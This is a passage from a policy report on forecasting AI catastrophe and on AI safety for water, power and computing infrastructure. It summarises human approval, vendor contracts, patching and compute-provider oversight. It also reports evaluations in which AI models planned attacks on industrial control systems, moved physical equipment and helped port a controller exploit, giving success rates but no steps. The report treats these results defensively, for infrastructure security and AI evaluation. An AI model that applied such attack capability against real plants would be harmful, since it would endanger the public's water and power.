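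In May–June 2026 the panel's experts put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. These figures are much lower than the Delphi survey's, but the panel defined a catastrophe as one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, a far higher threshold than the survey used. A regulator who quoted either set of figures without its definition would mislead people.

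The panel has also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its members forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast in each of the three groups was between 3 and 4 hours. The evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

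Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI wouldn't solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy, where most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

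A median date for some dangerous capability is therefore a poor deadline for safety work. It would be safer for a precaution to take effect when a model passes a test for that capability, whatever the year.

### People against AI forecasters

In 2026 AI systems largely caught up with the best human forecasters. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

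Good Judgment has a commercial reason to object, but its criticisms are worth taking seriously. The human forecasts date from 2024 and came from superforecasters who worked largely alone and updated little, which is not how they normally work. The institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time and promised a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

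Dominus (2026) tested that suspicion more widely in *The Copier Line*. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been given, and none demonstrably beat it after correction for the number of tests. This result is unfavourable to Cassi AI, but the superforecasters' median also failed the test.

In contests on the forecasting site Metaculus, people and machines answer the same live questions, so the human baseline is up to date. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that as late as May, AI was approaching the combined forecast of the site's ordinary users but remained far behind its professionals. An AI came third in the spring Metaculus Cup. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a bot was leading the summer Cup on 20 August, with people in second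 and third place. AFP reported that AI systems held the top two places when the Cup ended in September, the first time an AI had won the contest.

In a more controlled comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots (p = 0.935). It scored each question as 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the professionals' probability for the actual outcome to the bots', then averaged the scores. The professionals led by 0.26 points, roughly the difference between saying 70.2% and saying 70%. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20.03 points, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability the bots gave it. Good Judgment's remark that Metaculus professionals win "by a large margin" was true in 2025 but is now out of date.

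Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so someone has to judge which bots to rely on.

### What is left for human forecasters

As Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI forecaster answers almost at once, so AI will probably do most routine estimation. But forecasting contests consist mainly of questions that resolve within months, and much safety work depends on other kinds of questions.

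Policy makers want conditional forecasts, such as how many outbreaks would follow if regulators required a human to approve every chlorine change. The Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander spoke to thought AI had improved but was still behind top superforecasters.

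Causal questions are even harder. Suppose utilities that install AI agents turn out to have fewer outages. The agents may have helped, or richer utilities with newer pumps may have bought more agents. A forecaster can distinguish between these explanations by estimating the outcome for each combination of wealth, pump age, staffing and so on. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a person but take a machine little effort. The institute is testing whether such estimates are any good with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

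Nobody seems able to forecast AI progress itself. Alexander reports that earlier in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem in 2026.

Some forecasting work would still need a person even if models improved. Someone has to decide which questions deserve an answer, and notice that a question resolved by "a regulator publishes a report" will miss outbreaks in places with weak regulators. An AI forecaster that searches the news won't find out that a maintenance crew skipped a calibration last month. A forecaster who phones the control engineers could learn this, and may make better forecasts than one who doesn't.

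The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes an automated dashboard of catastrophic risk estimates from leading AI models. In September 2026, the median estimate from four models was a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a 6% chance by 2050, both higher than the estimates from the panel's experts. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. All four models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so their estimates are hardly independent, and both companies have an interest in the answer. People outside those companies should check such forecasts for shared errors.

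### Risk models in other hazardous industries

Companies that run dangerous plants build risk models and rarely ask a forecasting tournament for a single probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modeling as two tasks done together: setting out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each pathway is.

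For the water utility, with invented numbers, one pathway might run as follows. There is a 20% chance in a given year that the chlorine sensor drifts, a 50% chance that the agent then recommends too low a dose, a 10% chance that the operator approves it, and a 30% chance that no laboratory sample catches the problem in time. Multiplied together:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3% a year

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that sensor drift and operator approval are independent. If sensors tend to drift during storms, when operators are busy and approve half of what they see, the answer is 1.5%, five times as high. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies. They also object to treating an AI model's test scores as a measure of risk. A high score on a hacking test is one input to a risk model, which also needs to include who would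 attack, what they would attack and what would stop them.

A chain like this partly solves the problem with rare events, because each link can be tested separately. Nobody can score a forecast of 0.3% a year for one city, but operators approve or reject recommendations every week, and engineers can check sensors as often as they like.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all of them combine probabilities with fixed requirements that must hold whatever the probabilities are. For example, US certification rules for airliners require a catastrophic system failure to be extremely improbable, which the regulator interprets in its guidance as about one in a billion flight hours. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophic one, however unlikely an engineer calculates that single failure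 to be. In the water example, the minimum dose set in the controller is a fixed requirement of this kind.

Most risk forecasters work for the company that creates the risk. In aviation, the manufacturer's safety engineers analyse the aircraft's systems. US rules for licensing new reactors have required the operator to complete a probabilistic risk assessment before loading fuel. The operator's risk engineers usually produce the assessment with consultants' help, other engineers review it against a technical standard, and the regulator's staff can question it. Actuaries, who estimate losses for insurers, come closest to a licensed profession of forecasters, with exams, a code of conduct and disciplinary panels.

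Regulators can judge a bank's risk model by its record because markets test it every day. The model estimates the loss that a trading desk should exceed on only 1% of days, or about 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days. Under international banking standards, ten or more such days in a year put the model in a "red zone", where supervisors presume it is faulty and require the bank to hold more capital. Reactor accidents are too rare to provide such a record, so regulators have to examine how the modellers reached their answer. The same applies to models of AI catastrophe.

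Touzet and colleagues outline a similar arrangement for AI in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits on acceptable risk set in advance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on signatories to model systemic risks. Developers are the right people to start this work, but modeling the later steps in the chain requires engineers from utilities, hospitals and banks. Touzet and colleagues leave the acceptable limits to policymakers, which seems right. A forecaster can estimate that a risk is 0.3% a year, but has no special authority to say whether that is tolerable for the people drinking the water.

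### What a forecaster should answer for

Early on 6 April 2009 an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck the Italian city of L'Aquila and killed 309 people. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and a local technician had alarmed residents with predictions based on radon gas. Six days before the earthquake, members of Italy's Major Risks Commission met in the city to assess the situation. Shortly before the meeting Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection department, told a television reporter that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, a claim that seismology didn't support. He agreed when the reporter suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine.

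Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter, alleging that they had assessed the risk superficially and given false reassurance, and that this had led some residents who usually went outside after a tremor to stay in bed. Much of the foreign press wrongly reported that the seven were accused of failing to predict the earthquake. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested.

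An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014. It held De Bernardinis responsible for the reassurance and cut his sentence to a suspended two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

The scientists had faced an acute case of the problem of rare events. An international commission that reported in 2011, after the earthquake, found that a burst of tremors can raise the short-term chance of a large earthquake a hundredfold or more and still leave it below 1% a day. The residents of L'Aquila needed to hear both that a large earthquake was unlikely and that the danger was far higher than normal.

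A fair rule would judge forecasters on their method and their words, not the outcome. When a careful forecaster gives events a 1% chance, about one in a hundred will happen, and she shouldn't lose her career when one does. She should be able to show what question she answered, what evidence she had, how uncertain she was and who was paying her. A forecaster who says 0.1% without looking at the sensor records has failed even if nothing goes wrong.

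Professional standards could also require more than the appeal court did. If an official turns a forecaster's "unlikely" into "safe", the forecaster who learns of it ought to correct it publicly, because nobody else is as well placed to notice. Prison is a poor way to enforce this duty because it gives experts a reason to refuse to advise, or to warn about everything until people stop listening. Losing a post on an advisory panel or having to publish a correction would put some pressure on careless forecasters without scaring off careful ones. No body yet exists that could impose either penalty for forecasts of AI risk.

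### False precision and conflicts of interest

Critics of forecasting object that a figure such as 0.47% implies knowledge that no one has. For AI catastrophes, they are largely right that such precision is unjustified. The dashboard's models produced estimates for 2050 that differed by a factor of five, and no track record can show which of them to believe.

However, dropping the numbers would make things worse. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If they had used numbers, they would have seen at once that they disagreed.

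A more useful question is whether the decision would change anywhere within the plausible range. If the range is 1% to 5%, the $30 million safeguard is worth buying throughout, and false precision does no harm. If the range is 0.1% to 1%, it includes the break-even point of 0.3%, and reporting only "0.47%" would favor buying the safeguard while hiding the plausible values that favor not buying it. The utility could then pay for better evidence on the least well-supported step in the estimate, or look for a cheap fixed limit that makes the estimate matter less.

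Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. A developer that models its own risks gains from a low estimate, while an organisation that raises money to prevent catastrophe may gain from a high one. Companies that sell AI forecasts and companies that sell human forecasts both publish comparisons between the two. Scoring, the safeguard forecasters usually cite, works well for interest rates and elections, because anyone who shades the numbers loses accuracy and eventually customers. It fails for a rare catastrophe, where lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% barely changes a forecaster's score and might save a client a great deal of money.

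So the checks need to be strictest on questions where forecasts can't be scored. A developer should submit its risk model, including the assumptions and individual estimates, to reviewers it can't choose or dismiss. Regulators could also commission a second estimate from people with the opposite interest. The two estimates may well stay far apart, as they did in 2022, but a regulator who can see at which step they differ at least knows what to investigate.

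## Operators of power, water and computing infrastructure

For infrastructure operators, AI safety means both using AI safely in their own facilities and withstanding attacks that AI has made easier for hackers. A water company that buys no AI avoids the dangers of a faulty agent, but it still has to defend itself against hackers who use AI.

Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) see the same pattern in AI, with more at stake. When a model fails at a bank, a customer may get an unnecessary fraud alert, but a failed control system at a utility can leave a town without power or water. *Load-Bearing* recommends building in safeguards now, because changing course will cost far more once the plants depend on AI.

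### Whether a language model belongs in the plant

In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published guidance on AI in operational technology. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom helped write it. It has four principles: understand the risks particular to AI, consider whether each use in the plant is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The NSA (2025), a US intelligence agency that also took part, summarised the advice on adoption as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

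The agencies divide an industrial network into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 up to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Small predictive models, such as one that spots a failing generator, are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The imaginary water utility is therefore unusual in letting an agent built on a language model send commands to its pumps.

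The agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they are unreliable and tend to invent plausible but false answers. Models have improved a great deal in the year since, so this argument may be weaker now. The guidance's other concerns are less dated. Engineers can't easily audit why a model chose a particular dose, and AI systems may not meet the safety certification that industrial equipment needs.

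The chlorine dose is plainly a safety decision. Pump schedules also affect safety, though less obviously, because a sudden loss of pressure can draw dirty water into the pipes through leaks. By letting the agent change the schedules alone, the utility may have given it a safety decision without noticing. Fixed pressure limits in the controller would remove much of this risk.

Before buying an AI system, operators should ask whether an established technology would do the job. Conventional controllers have adjusted chlorine doses to match sensor readings for decades, so the case for using a language model there is weak. In the agencies' example, the buyer of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. Written targets give managers grounds to remove a system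 that misses them.

The agencies also prefer designs that send data from the plant to the AI system without giving that system standing access to the plant. The agent could then recommend a pump schedule, but a person would have to enter it. Manual entry removes much of the labour saving the vendor is selling. A utility could reasonably require it for chlorine dosing but allow automatic changes to pumping within fixed limits.

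### What to demand of vendors

A utility can't inspect most of what it buys, so the guidance relies heavily on contracts. It has six main demands, which would apply to the water utility's agent as follows:

| What the utility demands | What it would mean for the agent |
|---|---|
| Explicit details of AI features | The vendor can't slip a new AI function into a routine update |
| A list of software components, and where the model runs | Engineers know whose model and which data centre they depend on |
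| Notice if the AI may give bad advice or act wrongly | If the agent trusted a drifting sensor in another city, this utility hears about it |
| A policy on the use of plant data | The vendor can't train models on the utility's data without permission |
| Operation on site, or without a constant internet connection | Pump planning continues when the outside line fails |
| A way to disable AI features that the utility controls | Operators can turn the agent off without calling the vendor |

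The demand that vendors report bad advice is probably the most valuable, because their existing disclosure policies mostly cover flaws that hackers could exploit. An agent's reliance on a faulty sensor is not such a flaw, so a vendor could leave it undisclosed without breaking a normal security policy.

The guidance does not oblige vendors to accept these terms. A large power company can insist on them, but a town with 3,000 customers will usually get the standard contract. Small utilities would do better to buy jointly or to use clauses that an industry body has already negotiated.

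### Human approval and manual control

The agencies want operators and engineers involved in critical decisions, and they advise limiting AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. They are most cautious about systems that change the controls directly, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices.

Human approval works only if the person has time to check each request. If the agent asks for 60 approvals in a 12-hour shift, and comparing each with a second sensor takes ten minutes, the checks would take ten hours, so the operator would approve most requests unread. The utility could require approval only for the few changes that could hurt someone and put hard limits on the rest. The agencies also suggest training staff to check AI outputs by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own eyes and ears.

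When the AI system fails, the plant should revert to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies advise setting thresholds for this in advance, so that staff don't have to debate during an incident whether the agent is performing badly enough to switch off. They also warn that staff who rely on AI lose the skills they need to run equipment without it. Only 15% of respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. Some of the other 85% could presumably keep part of the service going. A utility can test its own capacity by switching the agent off for three days.

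"Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," the agencies write, meaning safety that depends on control equipment working correctly. They leave each organisation to decide which humans are responsible, and say it should define the roles of everyone involved, including data owners, model developers and users. They also want logs to record an AI system's decisions under its own identity, separate from any person's. Without such logs, an investigator might not be able to tell whether the operator or the AI agent cut the chlorine dose.

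All of this guidance is voluntary, unlike the reliability standards that bind large North American power companies. The agencies also acknowledge that existing technical standards for AI were written largely for office computer systems, so an engineer who wants to follow the guidance has few detailed rules to apply.

### How much AI helps attackers

In the summer of 2026, hackers attacked hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) attributes the attacks to Iranian hackers. Most of the weaknesses were old. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with unrelated systems. Utilities could have fixed these problems without any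 knowledge of AI.

Getting into an industrial plant's network is easier than damaging the plant. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery, and their effect depended on whether the attacker understood it. An attacker who did destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the refrigeration system. If AI can supply that understanding, plants will lose the protection that attackers' ignorance has given them.

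*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports on a 2026 study in which the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to put together the steps needed to reach set objectives. Of nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the strongest non-American model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the strongest American one in 5.2%.

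These differences are too large to be due to chance. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, and chance would move a result of 36% by only about six percentage points either way. But Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test or tell whether the low scorers lacked ability or refused to help.

The models only planned attacks, using information that a real attacker would first have to gather. But Frenos's chief technology officer said the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that a better one might have raised the scores. Frenos also has a commercial interest in alarming results because, according to CyberSecTools' *Frenos Simulated OT Pen Testing Platform*, its product simulates attacks on the networks of utilities and other industrial companies.

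Tests on real equipment have had mixed results. In a test that the consultancy Booz Allen ran in an isolated laboratory, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). Researchers at the security company Forescout had more difficulty when they used Claude to help adapt a known attack from one model of controller to another. The work took hours and hundreds of dollars, and ended when the controller stopped working (Kovacs, 2026, *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*). An attacker who disabled a water utility's controller this way would not gain control of the pumps, but might still cut off a town's water.

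Unlike Booz Allen and Forescout, the UK AI Security Institute does not sell security. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two practice networks, one of which involved a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power the models could use produced roughly the same extra progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. An attacker with a larger budget can therefore get further with the same model.

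None of these tests measures how often an attack on a working utility would succeed. That depends partly on whether the utility has changed its passwords and separated its networks, which many had not done by last summer.

### Preparing for attacks that succeed

In June 2026 the acting head of CISA called major disruptions to infrastructure inevitable. *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026) describes a shift in US strategy from preventing attacks towards recovering from them. In May the agency had already started an initiative called CI Fortify, which tells operators to plan for a crisis in which telephone lines, the internet and vendors may all be unreliable and intruders may already be inside the control network. An AI agent that runs in a distant data centre would be no use in such a crisis, so a utility that can't pump water without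 one would not be prepared. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that the initiative isn't binding but would be hard to ignore after an incident, for instance in a lawsuit or an insurance dispute.

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, argued that keeping essential services running should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. The coalition, an industry group whose founders include companies that sell security for industrial systems, held four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the security industry. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover basic cybersecurity, defences that use AI, and resilience during disruption. They include extra protection for old equipment that can't be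 patched and more money for underfunded operators.

John Strand, who owns a security firm, told The IT Nerd that the advice in such reports is all good but that operators needed it 15 or 20 years ago. Much industrial equipment has run for decades and is hard to replace, and some of it can't be separated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. His objection is stronger against advice that assumes a utility can rebuild its network than against advice to practise running without it.

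The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) brings together nearly fifty large companies from energy, water, transport, finance, communications and information technology. *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* (Geller, 2026) reports that in November the alliance advised chief executives to decide which assets matter most and to test how they would respond and recover. At the water utility, that would mean agreeing in advance that disinfection and pressure come before billing. It would also mean wiping a spare controller, restoring it from a backup and timing the job, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work.

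The alliance's members are very large companies such as Duke Energy, Amazon and JPMorganChase, so its advice could suit only companies with large security departments. Its leaders told Utility Dive that they also want to consult small utilities, which may know less about cybersecurity but are mostly very good at handling crises. Crews that have restored water after a hurricane, for example, have already practised much of what the alliance recommends.

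### Patching quickly or patching carefully

AI also helps defenders find software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had decided not to release publicly. The first members were mainly large technology and security companies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). By June the programme had found more than 10,000 high-severity flaws in its partners' software, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026).

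When someone finds a software flaw, the software company has to write a patch, and each utility that uses the software has to install it. A bad patch that would only interrupt email in an office might stop a pump in a treatment plant, so engineers want to test patches on spare equipment first. While they test, the flaw remains open, and attackers can often identify it by studying the patch.

Some invented numbers show how AI changes the choice. Suppose a failure caused by a patch costs the utility $2 million. An untested patch has a 5% chance of causing one and a tested patch 1%, so testing saves 4% of $2 million, or $80,000. A successful attack would cost $10 million. Testing is worthwhile as long as

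weekly chance of attack × $10 million × weeks of testing < $80,000

If the chance of an attack through the open flaw is 0.2% a week, waiting costs $20,000 a week and the engineers have four weeks for tests. If AI helps attackers and the chance rises to 1%, waiting costs $100,000 a week and they have less than six days. A third option is to block outside access to the vulnerable machine during testing, which lowers the chance of attack and restores some of the lost time. Strand's point about old equipment also applies here, since some machines can't be cut off.

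A run of outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 drew attention to the risks of patching in a hurry. Failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, but Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own. The outages therefore support the worry about hasty patching only in the NSA's case.

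The failures were still useful as an unplanned drill. In *The Day the Screens Go Dark*, Slotnick (2026) concluded from them that no safeguard is immune to unforeseen failures. An airline or a water company has to cope with a network outage whatever its cause.

### Replacing old cryptography

Some flaws are in cryptography, the mathematics that software uses to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography. Those standards use different mathematical problems,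 which researchers chose to resist future quantum computers.

Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US government and defence networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards, The Record reported. Water and power companies will have to make the same switch, but it will take them longer.

One reason is the age and size of their equipment. The smallest digital signature in the main new US signature standard is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common older type. A radio link to a remote pumping station, running at 9,600 bits a second, would take about a twentieth of a second to send the old signature and two seconds to send the new one. Short commands that each need a signature could become too slow to be useful. Some old controllers may also lack the memory for the new algorithms, and the utility would have to replace them.

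The engineers' first job is to list where the plant uses cryptography. Many industrial devices exchange commands with no encryption, so the switch doesn't affect them. Remote logins and software updates matter most. If someone could forge a manufacturer's signature, a controller might accept malicious software as a genuine update. Only the manufacturer can change how it signs its updates, so the utility's contract should set a date for that change. A rushed switch could break working equipment, as a rushed patch can.

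### Utilities that lack money and staff

All of this advice requires someone to carry it out. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky count about 450 large American water systems, 4,500 medium-sized ones and some 45,000 that serve 3,300 people or fewer. They place many of the small systems below a "cyber poverty line", without the money, staff or expertise to defend themselves. About 80% of all US water systems lack even basic protections. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to strengthen its oversight by reinterpreting existing rules, but it withdrew the reinterpretation after opposition from the water sector and legal challenges.

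There is a strong argument against holding a village waterworks to the same duties as a large power company. Duties it can't carry out protect no one, and fines would shrink its already small budget. It still needs some oversight or help, because unsafe water can make residents ill.

Public money is the most direct answer. A Senate bill would set tiered cybersecurity standards and provide $600 million a year for water systems. Spread evenly over roughly 50,000 systems, that is about $12,000 each, which wouldn't pay for a single employee. The money would go further if systems shared engineers. If one engineer costs $150,000 a year and looks after 20 small systems, the 45,000 smallest would need 2,250 engineers, costing about $340 million a year. Finding that many people who understand both pumps and computer security might be harder than finding the money. The engineers could begin with the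 weaknesses that hackers exploited last summer, such as default passwords, which are quick to change.

Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the administration had slashed the funding and staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and proposed further cuts. *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) reported that auditors found federal agencies had not taken required steps to protect their own operational technology. Utilities have still received some direct help, including a pilot programme in Texas that checks water systems for weaknesses free of charge.

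Manufacturers could spare small utilities much of the work. A controller that won't start until someone sets a new password removes a weakness at every utility that buys it, without the utility needing an expert. The manufacturer can clearly prevent the problem at the lowest cost. But utilities keep controllers for decades, so safer new products do little for the ones already installed.

AI companies have also offered help. Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure* reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing grew from around 50 organisations to about 200, in more than 15 countries. In October 2026 Anthropic added the Anthropic Cyber Mission, which combines its models and engineers with security firms such as Dragos, CrowdStrike and Booz Allen to find and fix flaws in infrastructure and open-source software. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls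 out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, reports that the company had offered models and technical support to more than half the US states. The company is starting with a small group of infrastructure providers to learn what works, and it concedes that infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix".

The credits available to small utilities are modest. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes up to $15 million in credits for state and local governments, with a limit of $100,000 for each of the smaller ones, so the full sum would cover 150 of them at that limit. The credits pay for use of Claude, but a utility with no technical staff may have nobody to read what Claude finds. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a further $35 million in credits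 for developers of open-source software. Those could help a small utility more than direct credits would, because its equipment may contain the software these developers repair.

Help from an AI company can also stop. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic suspended its Glasswing partners' access to its newest models on 12 June 2026 and worked with the government to restore it. A utility should keep defences that work without such help. The company also chooses who receives its help. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that in April CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, although other government agencies did.

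ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* argues that the programme ties important institutions to Anthropic's products as the company prepares to sell shares. That may be true, but the repairs would be just as useful. A developer whose models make attacks easier has good reason to pay for some of the defence, and regulators might reasonably ask why the developer should decide how much. In August, more than 100 companies called for wider access to defensive models, but the advisers quoted in IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) thought training people to use them was the harder problem.

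### What compute providers can do

Compute providers are infrastructure operators themselves, and other infrastructure increasingly relies on them. Pendleton and colleagues point out that the power grid is coming to need AI, while AI needs data centres that run on power, water and telecommunications. If a grid company's control software runs in a data centre powered by that grid, one failure could take down both and make it harder to restart either. The compute provider can keep its own generators and tell customers which other services it depends on. The grid company can make sure it is able to restart without the cloud.

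Compute providers can also make AI safer for people who aren't their customers, starting by checking who rents their machines. Banks already verify customers' identities to prevent money laundering, and the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies do the same for foreign customers and report certain large training runs. A check might establish who owns a company that wants to rent 20,000 chips and what it intends to do with them.

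An order that large is hard to miss. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations on 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The training takes

10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

For nearly five months, the provider would see the chips running, the electricity they use and the bill. It would not need to read any of the customer's data to know that someone is training a large model.

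Cloud providers and developers share responsibility for securing models. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it elsewhere without the developer's safeguards. The provider controls the building, the hardware and its own administrators' access, while the developer decides which of its employees can reach the weights. A gap between their responsibilities is easy to overlook. In their guidance for utilities, CISA and ASD's ACSC want cloud providers to document their security obligations for AI specifically and customers to write those obligations into contracts. The same practice would suit developers, who have more to lose than utilities do.

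Providers can also report suspicious activity they notice, though the 2024 Homeland Security framework can't compel them to. If one company reports an attempted theft of model weights, others can watch for similar attempts. Reporting a customer expelled for fraud can also alert competitors, since that customer may open an account with one of them the next day.

### Compute providers as gatekeepers

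Some researchers would go further and have compute providers refuse service to dangerous customers. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues proposed that providers act as intermediaries between developers and governments. Providers would secure models, keep records, verify what customers do and in some cases enforce the rules. This approach is attractive because advanced AI needs many specialised chips, which a few companies own. Data centres are also much harder to move across borders than software, and their owners can cut off a customer's access.

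This works best against an unknown company that tries to train a very powerful model in secret, but poorly against most misuse. Someone who uses a finished model to plan an attack on a waterworks needs few chips, so they look like an ordinary customer to the provider. They may also run a downloaded model at home.

Monitoring customers more closely would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 100 are planning attacks, and a check that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers. Closing all of these accounts would cause a great deal of harm for a small gain. The provider could have a person review them first, but the reviewer would need to see what customers are doing, and many hospitals and banks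 would object to that.

Gatekeeping works best for large training runs, but it has problems even there. Several leading developers run their own data centres, and a company can't act as an independent check on itself. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to AI developers in which they have invested, and they sell AI products that compete with other customers' products, so they might be tempted to treat a rival's training run as suspicious. Developers also find ways to get the same ability from less computing. If one needed only a ninth as much, the training in the example would take 16 days and might fall below a fixed reporting threshold. A strict provider could also lose customers to a lax one abroad.

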